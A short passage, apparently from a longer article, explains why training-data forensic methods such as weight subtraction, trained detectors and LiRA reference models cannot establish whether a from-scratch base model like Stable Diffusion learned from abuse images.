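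A base model trained from scratch is a much harder case. It has no earlier version to subtract, and its weights started out random, a situation in which Horwitz and colleagues could do no better than guess. A detector would also need many example models with known training data, and training those would cost far too much, as would training LiRA's reference models. An investigator therefore cannot use any of these methods to determine whether Stable Diffusion itself learned from abuse images. Salama and colleagues leave even a simpler question, how many pictures a base model was trained on, to future research.
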